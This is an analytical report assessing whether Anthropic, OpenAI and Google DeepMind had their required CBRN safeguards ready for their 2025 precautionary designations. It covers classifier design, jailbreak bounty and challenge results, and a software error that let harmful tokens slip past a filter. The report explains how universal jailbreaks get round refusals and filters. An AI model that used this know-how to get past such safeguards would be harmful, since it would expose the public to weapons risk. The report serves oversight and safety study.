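# Were the required safeguards ready when AI developers made their 2025 precautionary capability designations?

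## What the safety frameworks required and what would count as ready

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which protections it must have in place once a model has them. Anthropic, a US developer, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI followed, and Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, announced its own framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, and all three developers have rewritten their frameworks at least once.

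Under each framework, the developer sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which its ordinary protections are no longer enough. It tests new models against that threshold and must have stronger protections in place before releasing any model that reaches it. The scheme depends on that order. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists preparing mitigation plans in advance as a core component of any such policy.

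The thresholds at issue in 2025 concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it can give meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables a novice to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's threshold does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches the first CCL for CBRN weapons if it can give a low-resourced actor significant assistance that substantially increases the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

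Each definition describes a real-world effect on a person, which no developer can measure directly before release. Developers use proxies instead: virology exam questions, exercises in finding faults in laboratory protocols, and the opinions of invited experts. A model can do well on all of these while nobody knows whether a novice could complete the task with its help. When a developer makes a precautionary designation, it treats the model as over the threshold because it cannot rule out that possibility, even though it has not shown that the model is over it.

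### The three designations

Anthropic made a precautionary designation for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on proxy tasks for CBRN weapons, and because some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

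OpenAI applied its precautionary designation to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) argues that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that enough gains, each minor in isolation, could bring a model to that level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that fifteen experts, eight of them internal, probed the model on attack scenarios and estimated that it gave substantial help with some stages compared with web searches. In separate tests, the model did not consistently complete all the bottleneck steps. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold, an early-warning mark set below the critical capability level (CCL), but did not determine whether it had reached the CCL itself.

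| Model | Release | Designation | The developer's wording of its doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | High capability, biological and chemical | "do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 1 August 2025 | CBRN alert threshold | "cannot rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached" the CCL |

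Anthropic's policy required it to apply the higher standard, although the company presented this as a choice. Under the version in force that spring, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "proactively decided" to launch under the higher standard, partly to practise running the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests cleared the model.

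A precautionary designation exists for the case in which the model really is over the threshold, and in that case an incomplete safeguard is as dangerous as it would be after a confirmed finding. Anthropic's policy also does not relax its requirements when the developer is unsure. These are reasons not to judge developers more leniently, even though one could argue that a trial run deserves some latitude and Anthropic warned that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

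### Misuse through the product and theft of the model

An attacker could get dangerous knowledge from a model by using the developer's product, where safeguards apply, or by stealing its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without those safeguards. All three frameworks therefore include protections against both misuse and theft.

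To limit misuse of their products, developers train models to decline dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round this training and any other safeguard. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can use it throughout a project. The developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect an attack to take many interactions with the model. The biosecurity specialists Anthropic consulted told it that most of the risk lies in long processes that need repeated interactions. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent probing, and Google DeepMind also expects many interactions over an extended period. On this view, a single leaked fact matters little. Anthropic stated that its new measures do not aim to stop people extracting commonly available single facts, or to defend against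 jailbreaks that are not universal.

Training alone is a weak defence, so developers add classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into categories. A real-time classifier scans prompts and answers as they pass and blocks the dangerous ones. An offline monitor reviews the traffic later, more slowly and thoroughly, so that staff can ban accounts or fix gaps in the safeguards.

Two figures describe a filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of dangerous items it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. Suppose a filter screens a set of exchanges that includes 100 dangerous ones, and it flags 150 exchanges, of which 90 are dangerous. Its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 60 per cent, because the other 60 flagged exchanges were harmless. A more sensitive setting raises recall but usually lowers precision, which in biology means blocking more scientists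 with legitimate questions.

Red-teaming is testing by people who try to defeat the safeguards. It can prove that a vulnerability exists, but it can't rule one out, because other testers, or the same testers with more time or access, might still find one.

### What Anthropic owed under ASL-3

ASL-3 is a package of two standards, one for deployment and one for security. It sits above ASL-2, the baseline that covered all of Anthropic's earlier models and that includes training models to refuse harmful requests and defending against opportunistic thieves. To meet the Deployment Standard, Anthropic must find its measures "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and it must satisfy seven criteria:

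1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it has sufficiently mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse, and commit to revising the map.
2. Defence in depth: build a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that slipped past the one before.
3. Red-teaming: demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools.
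4. Rapid remediation: show that it will find and repair jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system as a whole from meaningfully helping an adversary.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show the system running within the accepted range of risk, and define a process for reviewing it.
6. Trusted users: set criteria for giving vetted users a version with reduced safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls make up the difference.
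7. Third-party environments: document how the model meets all of the above when it runs on a partner's platform.

Anthropic has to "demonstrate" and "show", so the burden of proof is on the company, and the absence of reported disasters so far is not enough to meet it.

The Security Standard has the same structure. It requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic narrowed the employee category on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. State programmes that single out Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources are out of scope.

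The standard has four criteria. Anthropic must model the threats to its weights, document how the standard is met in partners' environments, and plan audits, which it expects to include independent tests by expert red-teamers. The remaining criterion, on security frameworks, is the longest and covers access controls around the weights, the integrity of software and hardware suppliers, monitoring, alignment with existing guidance, and staffing. Anthropic expected the staffing requirement to take up roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

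If the required protections are late, the policy also lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve interim measures that are faster or simpler to implement, such as blocking answers in a domain or switching to a weaker model for it. These measures must give the same level of assurance as the full standard. If none can, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, if the missing protections are for security, delete the weights. Under the policy, Anthropic could therefore release Claude Opus 4 with unfinished safeguards only if interim measures gave the same assurance.

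### What OpenAI owed for High capability

Under the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the safeguards for a model with High capability must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For biology and chemistry, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before external release, and security controls for the model itself.

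For misuse, OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims. The first is robustness, meaning that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model. The second is that monitoring will stop or catch abusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is trust-based access, meaning that the people who get the model will not misuse it in the way feared. An appendix gives examples of supporting measures, including refusal training, automatic blocking, human investigators and identity checks, and ways to test them, such as measuring how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak. OpenAI warns that this is not a "definitive checklist", so leaving a listed safeguard out of the product is not by itself a breach.

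For each safeguard it chooses, OpenAI must decide how to measure the safeguard's effect and what level of effect is required, but its framework does not specify those levels. OpenAI compiles the results, the residual risk and any notable limitations in an internal Safeguards Report.

OpenAI uses firmer language for security. It "will require" a list of practices for High models, including layered defences, strict access limits with multi-factor authentication, review of critical changes by more than one person, on-call staff at all hours and regular third-party audits. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not list which attackers are in and out of scope, so it is hard to tell whom a practice is meant to keep out, even if one can check that the practice exists.

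OpenAI's framework requires it to start work on the safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before the company makes a formal determination.

### Why Google DeepMind's obligation was weaker

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 4 February 2025, sets out what happens when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL), analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which an internal governance body reviews and approves. The framework describes mitigations as "central to most response plans", which allows for plans without them. A plan may put release on hold or, if the model is still far from the CCL, may only add more tests.

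When a model reaches the CCL, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and assesses them in a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. The company may make the model generally available only after a governance body has judged the case adequate. After release, it updates the case through further red-teaming.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) was unresolved. Unlike Anthropic's framework, Google DeepMind's has no rule that a model counts as having crossed a capability threshold when doubt remains. Read strictly, it required the company only to assess the model and make a plan.

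The security provisions are even less binding. For this CCL, the framework recommends controls "generally aligned with" Security Level 2 on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. It adopts RAND's principles but omits the specific measures RAND attached to them. Google DeepMind adds that its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them. Google DeepMind called the same level "required" in the model card six months later.

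The company went beyond this minimum. It launched the model with mitigations and a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. It is fair to measure those protections against the CCL process, since Google DeepMind cites the framework as the reason for the safety case. But a shortfall would be a less serious failing than the same shortfall at Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google DeepMind's framework had not clearly required the protections.

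### Why compliance is hard to check

Most of these requirements depend on terms that have no agreed measure, such as "robust", "promptly enough", "sufficiently" and "adequate". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in its comparison of safety frameworks that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The staffing figure in Anthropic's Security Standard is one of the few numbers that an outsider could compare with a reported fact.

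In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic explains that it sets no number of hours, level of access or pass mark because the right mark depends on the other defences, such as how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond to a jailbreak. This is sound engineering, since a filter that occasionally fails may be tolerable if repairs take a day but not if they take a month. However, it also means that Anthropic can always justify a weak result on one criterion by pointing to strength on another, and nobody outside the company can tell when that strength no longer makes up for the weakness.

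Each developer also judges its own compliance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group but can act without it. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its internal councils. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review of a later edition, found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

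The developers have also kept much of the evidence private. OpenAI published a summary of its Safeguards Report but withheld details that could help attackers, and Google DeepMind described its safety case but did not publish it. The developers have a good reason for this secrecy, but readers have only the developers' own accounts and whatever outside testers were free to report.

### Four tests of readiness

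The frameworks are worded so loosely that outsiders often can't verify whether a company complied. Readiness is easier to assess if it means passing four narrower tests.

To count as ready, a protection had to be running on release day in the product that customers could use. Plans, pilots and programmes still being built do not count. The tense of a document can therefore matter. The Deep Think card, for example, refers in one place to "planned deployment mitigations" and elsewhere to mitigations already in place.

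One test of readiness is whether a safeguard covered the threats in the threshold. A filter can work well but cover too few of them. Anthropic's threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but its real-time classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The same test applies to the kinds of thief a security programme is designed to stop and the platforms on which a model runs.

Whether a safeguard was ready depends partly on whether anyone tested it in the form that shipped. A safeguard combines a model, its filters and their settings, and test results may not hold when one of these changes. A filter that worked with an older model may do worse with a more capable one. A patch that fixes a vulnerability after the last round of testing is untested until someone attacks the patched system.

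One test of readiness is whether the safeguards met the requirement as worded before the designation. A developer that changes its standard shortly before having to meet it can pass without improving its safeguards. The relevant texts are OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of February 2025, and version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force from 31 March 2025 until it was amended on 14 May. Where the wording sets no pass mark, the evidence can show only whether the developer produced the demonstration it had promised and whether outside results are consistent with that demonstration.

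## The warnings of early 2025 and what was already being built

In the last week of February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each warned publicly that a coming model might cross a weapons threshold. Google DeepMind published no warning as explicit, but in May it held back Deep Think for more safety tests. The releases that brought the precautionary designations came 29 to 142 days after these statements.

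| Developer | Public statement | Protective work under way by then | Designation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 February: the next model may need ASL-3 | A bug bounty, rapid-response research, a research version of the classifiers | 22 May, Claude Opus 4 | 87 |
| OpenAI | 25 February: models are close to High in biology | Refusal training, filtering of training data, monitoring for CBRN misuse | 17 July, ChatGPT agent | 142 |
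| OpenAI | 18 June: upcoming models should reach High | Early versions of the whole plan, running on the o3 model | 17 July, ChatGPT agent | 29 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 May: Deep Think needs more safety evaluation | Unclear, as the company gave no start date for its CBRN measures | 1 August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 73 |

The companies knew more than the public did, and knew it sooner. OpenAI tested deep research, a tool that carries out long research tasks on the web, for dangerous capabilities before launching it. But it didn't publish the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, until weeks after the launch, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Anthropic tested several versions of its February model while still training it. Their own results therefore gave Anthropic at least 87 days' notice and OpenAI at least 142.

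### Anthropic's 87 days

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, it kept the model under ASL-2, its baseline standard. The first test results were so mixed that the team running the tests and the team assigned to criticise them went through several extra rounds of review before the company decided. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* described the model as "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds", but also reported "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Both statements could be true if the next model were sufficiently more capable.

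Outsiders noticed the warnings. On the day of release, blogger Lawrence Wu's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) listed bioweapons research first among the card's highlights. The review *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* concluded that "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone".

Anthropic said it had made "significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness and the implementation of relevant safeguards" and was speeding up work on targeted classifiers and monitoring. Its one example of progress was its research on Constitutional Classifiers, the real-time classifiers it would later use on Claude Opus 4. It did not list which ASL-3 requirements it had already met, so readers in February could not tell how much work was left.

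Anthropic made the firm commitment only after the 3.7 launch, when it decided to put its next top model under stronger protection even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. Its announcement places the decision "in the lead up to" releasing Claude Opus 4, but neither account gives a date. Any work that waited for the decision had less than the 87 days between the two releases, possibly much less.

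Much of the groundwork predated the warning. Anthropic had run a bug bounty in 2024, paying outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and it invited the same people back in 2025. In November 2024, *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024), a study that Anthropic helped to fund, tested a way to repair a filter after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. A language model writes many variants of the attack, and the developer retrains the filter on them. On the study's benchmark, this made attacks substantially less successful, including some unlike the examples, and the filter refused only modestly more harmless questions. This was evidence that fast repair could work, but a benchmark result doesn't show that a developer has a team on call to do it.

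The classifiers were further along. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a study in which 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of them. Anthropic had published that research before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In February, Anthropic had a tested method but still had to turn it into a product. It acknowledged that its large-scale tests had used earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless questions, so they might be easier to bypass. Testers in a public challenge had attacked classifiers trained to block questions about chemical weapons, but the first classifiers on Claude Opus 4 covered biological weapons.

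Anthropic therefore had to build, tune and test a release version that spring. It did part of the testing by running the new classifiers on the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a pre-launch bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes.

### OpenAI's rehearsal on o3

OpenAI had more time to prepare. In the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it reported that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future" and said it was "intensifying" its investments in safeguards. It already filtered some dangerous material out of its training data, trained its models to refuse, and monitored for CBRN misuse.

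Under the framework in force in February, OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk after mitigations was rated medium or below. On 15 April, 49 days after the warning and about a third of the way through the notice period, the company replaced that rule with its "sufficiently minimize" requirement, the standard it would have to meet.

In the same week, OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the smaller o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group found both below High, so they did not need the protections, but OpenAI began trying them out anyway. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* on 17 April that OpenAI had added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" to detect prompts about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's testers had spent 1,000 hours finding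 unsafe conversations, according to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI also gave an early version of the safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

By the time ChatGPT agent came out, the monitor had been running for three months on a product with real customers. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, that it had put initial versions of its full plan on "many current models, like o3", and had used the experience to improve its technical systems and "work out the kinks in our human review workflows". Staff can learn from live traffic how many alerts arrive on an ordinary day and how many are false, and a missed alert should matter less while the model is still below the threshold. Anthropic's pre-launch bounty could test whether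 skilled attackers got through, but staff could not learn much from it about ordinary users.

The rehearsal also helped with attack testing. Government testers started on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and OpenAI reported in July that universal jailbreaks from that work also succeeded on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The two systems evidently shared weaknesses, so OpenAI could start repairing them early. But testing o3 could not cover the whole product. o3 could search the web and run code, while ChatGPT agent could also operate a visual browser, use a terminal and connect to a user's files. OpenAI's filters had to screen the traffic to those tools too.

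In the June post, OpenAI also repeated its February forecast in firmer terms, saying it expected upcoming models to reach High. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level, but the company gave no exact date. Heidecke said that even 99 per cent performance would not be enough for the safeguards and that OpenAI needed "near perfection".

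OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the o3 family, 29 days after the post. That is too little time to build and test what it released, and OpenAI did not suggest otherwise, since most of the post describes systems already running. The post makes more sense as an announcement of nearly finished work than as a warning that prompted new work. However, in June OpenAI was still developing rules for giving vetted institutions a less restricted model, and it was still building that programme on release day.

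OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that the safeguards built on "more than a year of efforts in the biological and chemical domain". By that account, the work began before mid-July 2024, at least seven months before the February warning. The claim is hard to check and rather vague, because "efforts" could mean capability tests and threat models as easily as filters.

### Google DeepMind's delay of Deep Think

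Google presented Deep Think on 20 May as a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts, and that only trusted testers would have access in the meantime. In VentureBeat's *Inside Google AI leap*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of "a bit of extra time", which came to 73 days.

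Nobody outside Google could have inferred from the delay that a CBRN designation was coming. Google's stated reason was that the new mode was "defining the frontier", and it mentioned neither weapons nor a threshold. A model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a natural place to report how close the company's models were to a threshold. Google had announced that model in March, but Fortune found on 9 April that the company had still not published the card.

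Google said the extra time was for testing and did not mention building safeguards. Even the testing was unfinished when that time ended, as Google DeepMind had only interim results from its outside testers on 1 August. It had also run its capability evaluations on a preliminary version of Deep Think that differed slightly from the released version, although it did not think the differences mattered.

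At least some of Google DeepMind's safeguards seem to have come after the tests, since the company wrote that it had put "additional mitigations" in place in response to its CBRN assessment. But it followed principles from a technical paper it had published earlier in the year, and it described its security as "already" aligned with the level its framework sets for the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so the company's staff had some practice in responding to an alert, though not one about weapons.

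### Did the warnings start the work?

A developer that is ready on release day may have started building safeguards only after seeing alarming test results. If so, 87 days is roughly how long it takes to meet a standard like ASL-3. But the developer may have started long before, expecting that some model would eventually need the protections. In that case, 87 days is only how long it takes to finish the work, and a developer without the earlier research should expect to need much longer.

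The evidence suggests that work on the filters against misuse began before the warnings of early 2025. Anthropic recalls that universal jailbreaks were easy for almost anyone to use when it first committed to the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and that it took on the technical problem of changing this. Its classifier research and the rapid-response study address that problem, and both were public before the February warning. The evidence for OpenAI depends more on the company's own statements, but outsiders reported its o3 monitor 51 days after its first warning. OpenAI is unlikely to have designed, trained and tested the monitor from scratch in that time.

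The February results still led Anthropic to speed up work on its classifiers and then commit to using them on its next top model. Without those results, the company might have had a good research paper by May but no filter ready for Claude Opus 4. At Google DeepMind, the sequence of assessment and then mitigation fits the first explanation better, though the missing dates leave some doubt.

A company's progress on safeguards may also have affected when it issued a warning. A company whose safeguards are well advanced can comfortably announce that it will soon need them, while one that is far behind has a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's June post would fit that pattern. If so, the published intervals partly reflect when each company felt comfortable speaking, so they are a poor guide to how much time a less prepared developer would have.

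The work on weight security is harder to date. In February OpenAI listed further investment in security among its mitigations but gave no details. Anthropic's engineers had the ASL-3 Security Standard to design towards, but the company gave no example of security work that month. By May Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, some modelled on established practice at other organisations. Twelve weeks is very little time to install that many, which suggests the work started earlier. One of the most distinctive controls was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic still called it "preliminary" on release day.

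## Anthropic's real-time classifiers for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's main defence against misuse of Claude Opus 4 was a set of real-time classifiers on top of the model's refusal training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection such classifiers add by replaying a sample of attack prompts. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14 per cent against one trained to refuse. A classifier on the prompts cut the figure to 2 per cent, and adding a second one on the answers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

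### How the classifiers work

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of content the filter should block and content it should allow. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, borderline ones that could be legitimate but also bear on its threat models, and clearly permitted ones. It kept that list private, but it had published an earlier one on chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The permitted side of the published list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams, so that the filter learns to leave them to other safeguards.

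Developers then use the constitution to generate training data. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each of its categories, and another model discards any refusals. The developers expand this data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless questions from contractors to teach the filter what ordinary conversation looks like. To cover a new threat, a developer edits the constitution and generates new examples instead of collecting real ones by hand.

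Anthropic trains two language models on this data. The input classifier processes the whole prompt and determines whether to block it. The output classifier runs while the answer is being generated. After each token (a word or a fragment of one), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set level.

During training, the estimate after token *t* combines two quantities:

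$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t}\,\sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token *t*, and σ converts a score into a probability. The weight ω starts at 0, so at first only the latest score counts, which keeps the learning stable. It rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which the highest score so far counts instead. This matches how the filter works in use, where the system cannot reverse a decision to stop.

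A filter of this kind can detect a harmful answer but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues checked what users would have seen before each cut-off and found that harmful text had already got out in 1.17 per cent of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. They also found that, for a time, an error in the software surrounding the classifiers let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the team traced the result to this error, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

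### The first prototype

Anthropic's first large human test used a prototype that covered CBRN weapons in general. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded that same model. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew answers to ten forbidden questions. An automatic grader passed an answer if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. Only 183 of those invited were active, and the team estimates they spent more than 3,000 hours on the test over two months.

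The testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful tester had answers to six questions across all their reports. So the testers found no full universal jailbreak, but they did extract some harmful information.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to sell it. The test showed that a filter could withstand skilled attackers for two months, but it did not show that a filter with a usable refusal rate could do the same.

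The pass mark also drew criticism. Willison (2025), a software developer, objected on a personal weblog that it counted only universal jailbreaks, when a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still show "concerning gaps". Sharma and colleagues support the pass mark with a simple model of a weapons project in which every step has to succeed. They assume a novice completes a step 95 per cent of the time with a full answer and 50 per cent with a half-detailed one. They also suppose, based on their best tester, that an attacker gets full answers for 60 per cent of steps and half-detailed answers for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77.

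A novice with an unguarded model would complete all 20 steps about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). With the guarded model, the novice would complete them about 0.5 per cent of the time, roughly 67 times less often.

This result depends heavily on treating every failure as final. If the novice can instead repeat each failed step once, with the same odds, the chances of completing all 20 steps become 95 per cent and 34 per cent, and the ratio drops from 67 to about 3. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could probably recover from some errors by asking again, so Willison's objection has some force. A partial jailbreak is less useful than a universal one, but how much less depends on how easily an attacker can notice and retry a failed step.

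### The cheaper version and the public challenge

Anthropic next built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and gave them a much longer list of permitted content. It used them to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing power required rose by 23.7 per cent. These figures describe a research system from January 2025, not the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

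From 3 to 10 February 2025, the public could try to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was also protected by classifiers against chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who passed the first of eight questions, four passed all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic's account and *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by its testing partner HackerOne, both report that one person used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and two combined several jailbreaks.

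The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. A grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real novice would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have repaired them. But the challenge lasted only a week, and Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day, when it added rewards of $10,000 and $20,000.

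Anthropic was also reassured that the jailbroken answers were generally worse than an unguarded model's, since many jailbreaks make a model less capable. Across the eight questions, the answers that passed scored on average about 70 per cent as high as the unguarded model's. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers did better, by 4.8 to 4.4. The company also thought much of the gap arose because testers moved on as soon as they had passed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get.

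Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later measured how much jailbreaks degrade Claude Opus 4 itself. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and to 49 per cent under another. The loss varies too much between jailbreaks to count as a safeguard.

### What changed before release

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives (harmless content that a filter blocks). Either difference could have made them weaker. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of five sizes at a fixed rate of false positives, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks, and the larger input classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar attacks. More training data and more varied rewriting also helped, so Anthropic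 may have made up some of the loss that way.

Outsiders can't assess the trade-off because Anthropic did not publish the size of the deployed classifiers or their false-positive rate. It reported only that false positives had fallen "significantly" since the research phase and that it expected the classifiers to use a moderate amount of computing power.

The change of scope was larger. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that the launch classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon in the threshold. In a release-day update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company defined "ASL-3 uses of concern" as those that elicit information related to biological threats.

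Anthropic did not explain the narrower scope. It could clearly build a chemical filter, since the public had attacked one in February. Concern about refusing harmless requests may have been one reason. When Sharma and colleagues applied their less compute-intensive method to the broader CBRN constitution, it wrongly blocked about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic, several times the increase they had measured for chemical weapons alone. Anthropic may also have considered biology the likeliest route to mass casualties, and Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses. But the company kept its detailed threat models private, so outsiders cannot check whether they support leaving the other weapons out.

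For those weapons, Claude Opus 4 had no real-time classifiers. It still had its refusal training, and Anthropic could review some traffic afterwards. But Anthropic wrote that many effective and widely known universal jailbreaks could get round the refusals of most current models that lacked such classifiers.

### Results for the release candidate

Shortly before launch, Anthropic ran automated tests on a near-final version of its classifiers, the release candidate. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

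| Test | Material | Underlying model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Public questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | Release-candidate model | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Virology questions that leave out some clearly hazardous information | Release-candidate model | 72.3% |
| Internal trial | Material from Anthropic's own study of planning a biological attack | Release-candidate model | 100% |
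| Transformed prompts | 10,000 items made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 99.7% |
| Old bounty attacks | Successful prompts and answers from people who attacked an early prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

The two lowest figures, for WMDP and VCT, are the least worrying. For safety reasons, neither benchmark includes the questions most directly related to Anthropic's threat model, so Anthropic did not expect to block everything. A filter could let a third of these items pass and still block all the content relevant to that threat model. For the same reason, the figures are weak evidence that the filter does block that content. High blocking rates on these benchmarks may even be a drawback, since a filter that blocks questions outside the threat model could also hinder virologists' legitimate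 work.

The internal trial came closest to the threat Anthropic feared, so its 100 per cent result is the most relevant coverage figure. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts the trial included, or whether any participants were trying to evade a filter. The result shows that the classifiers detected the subject when people asked about it as the participants did.

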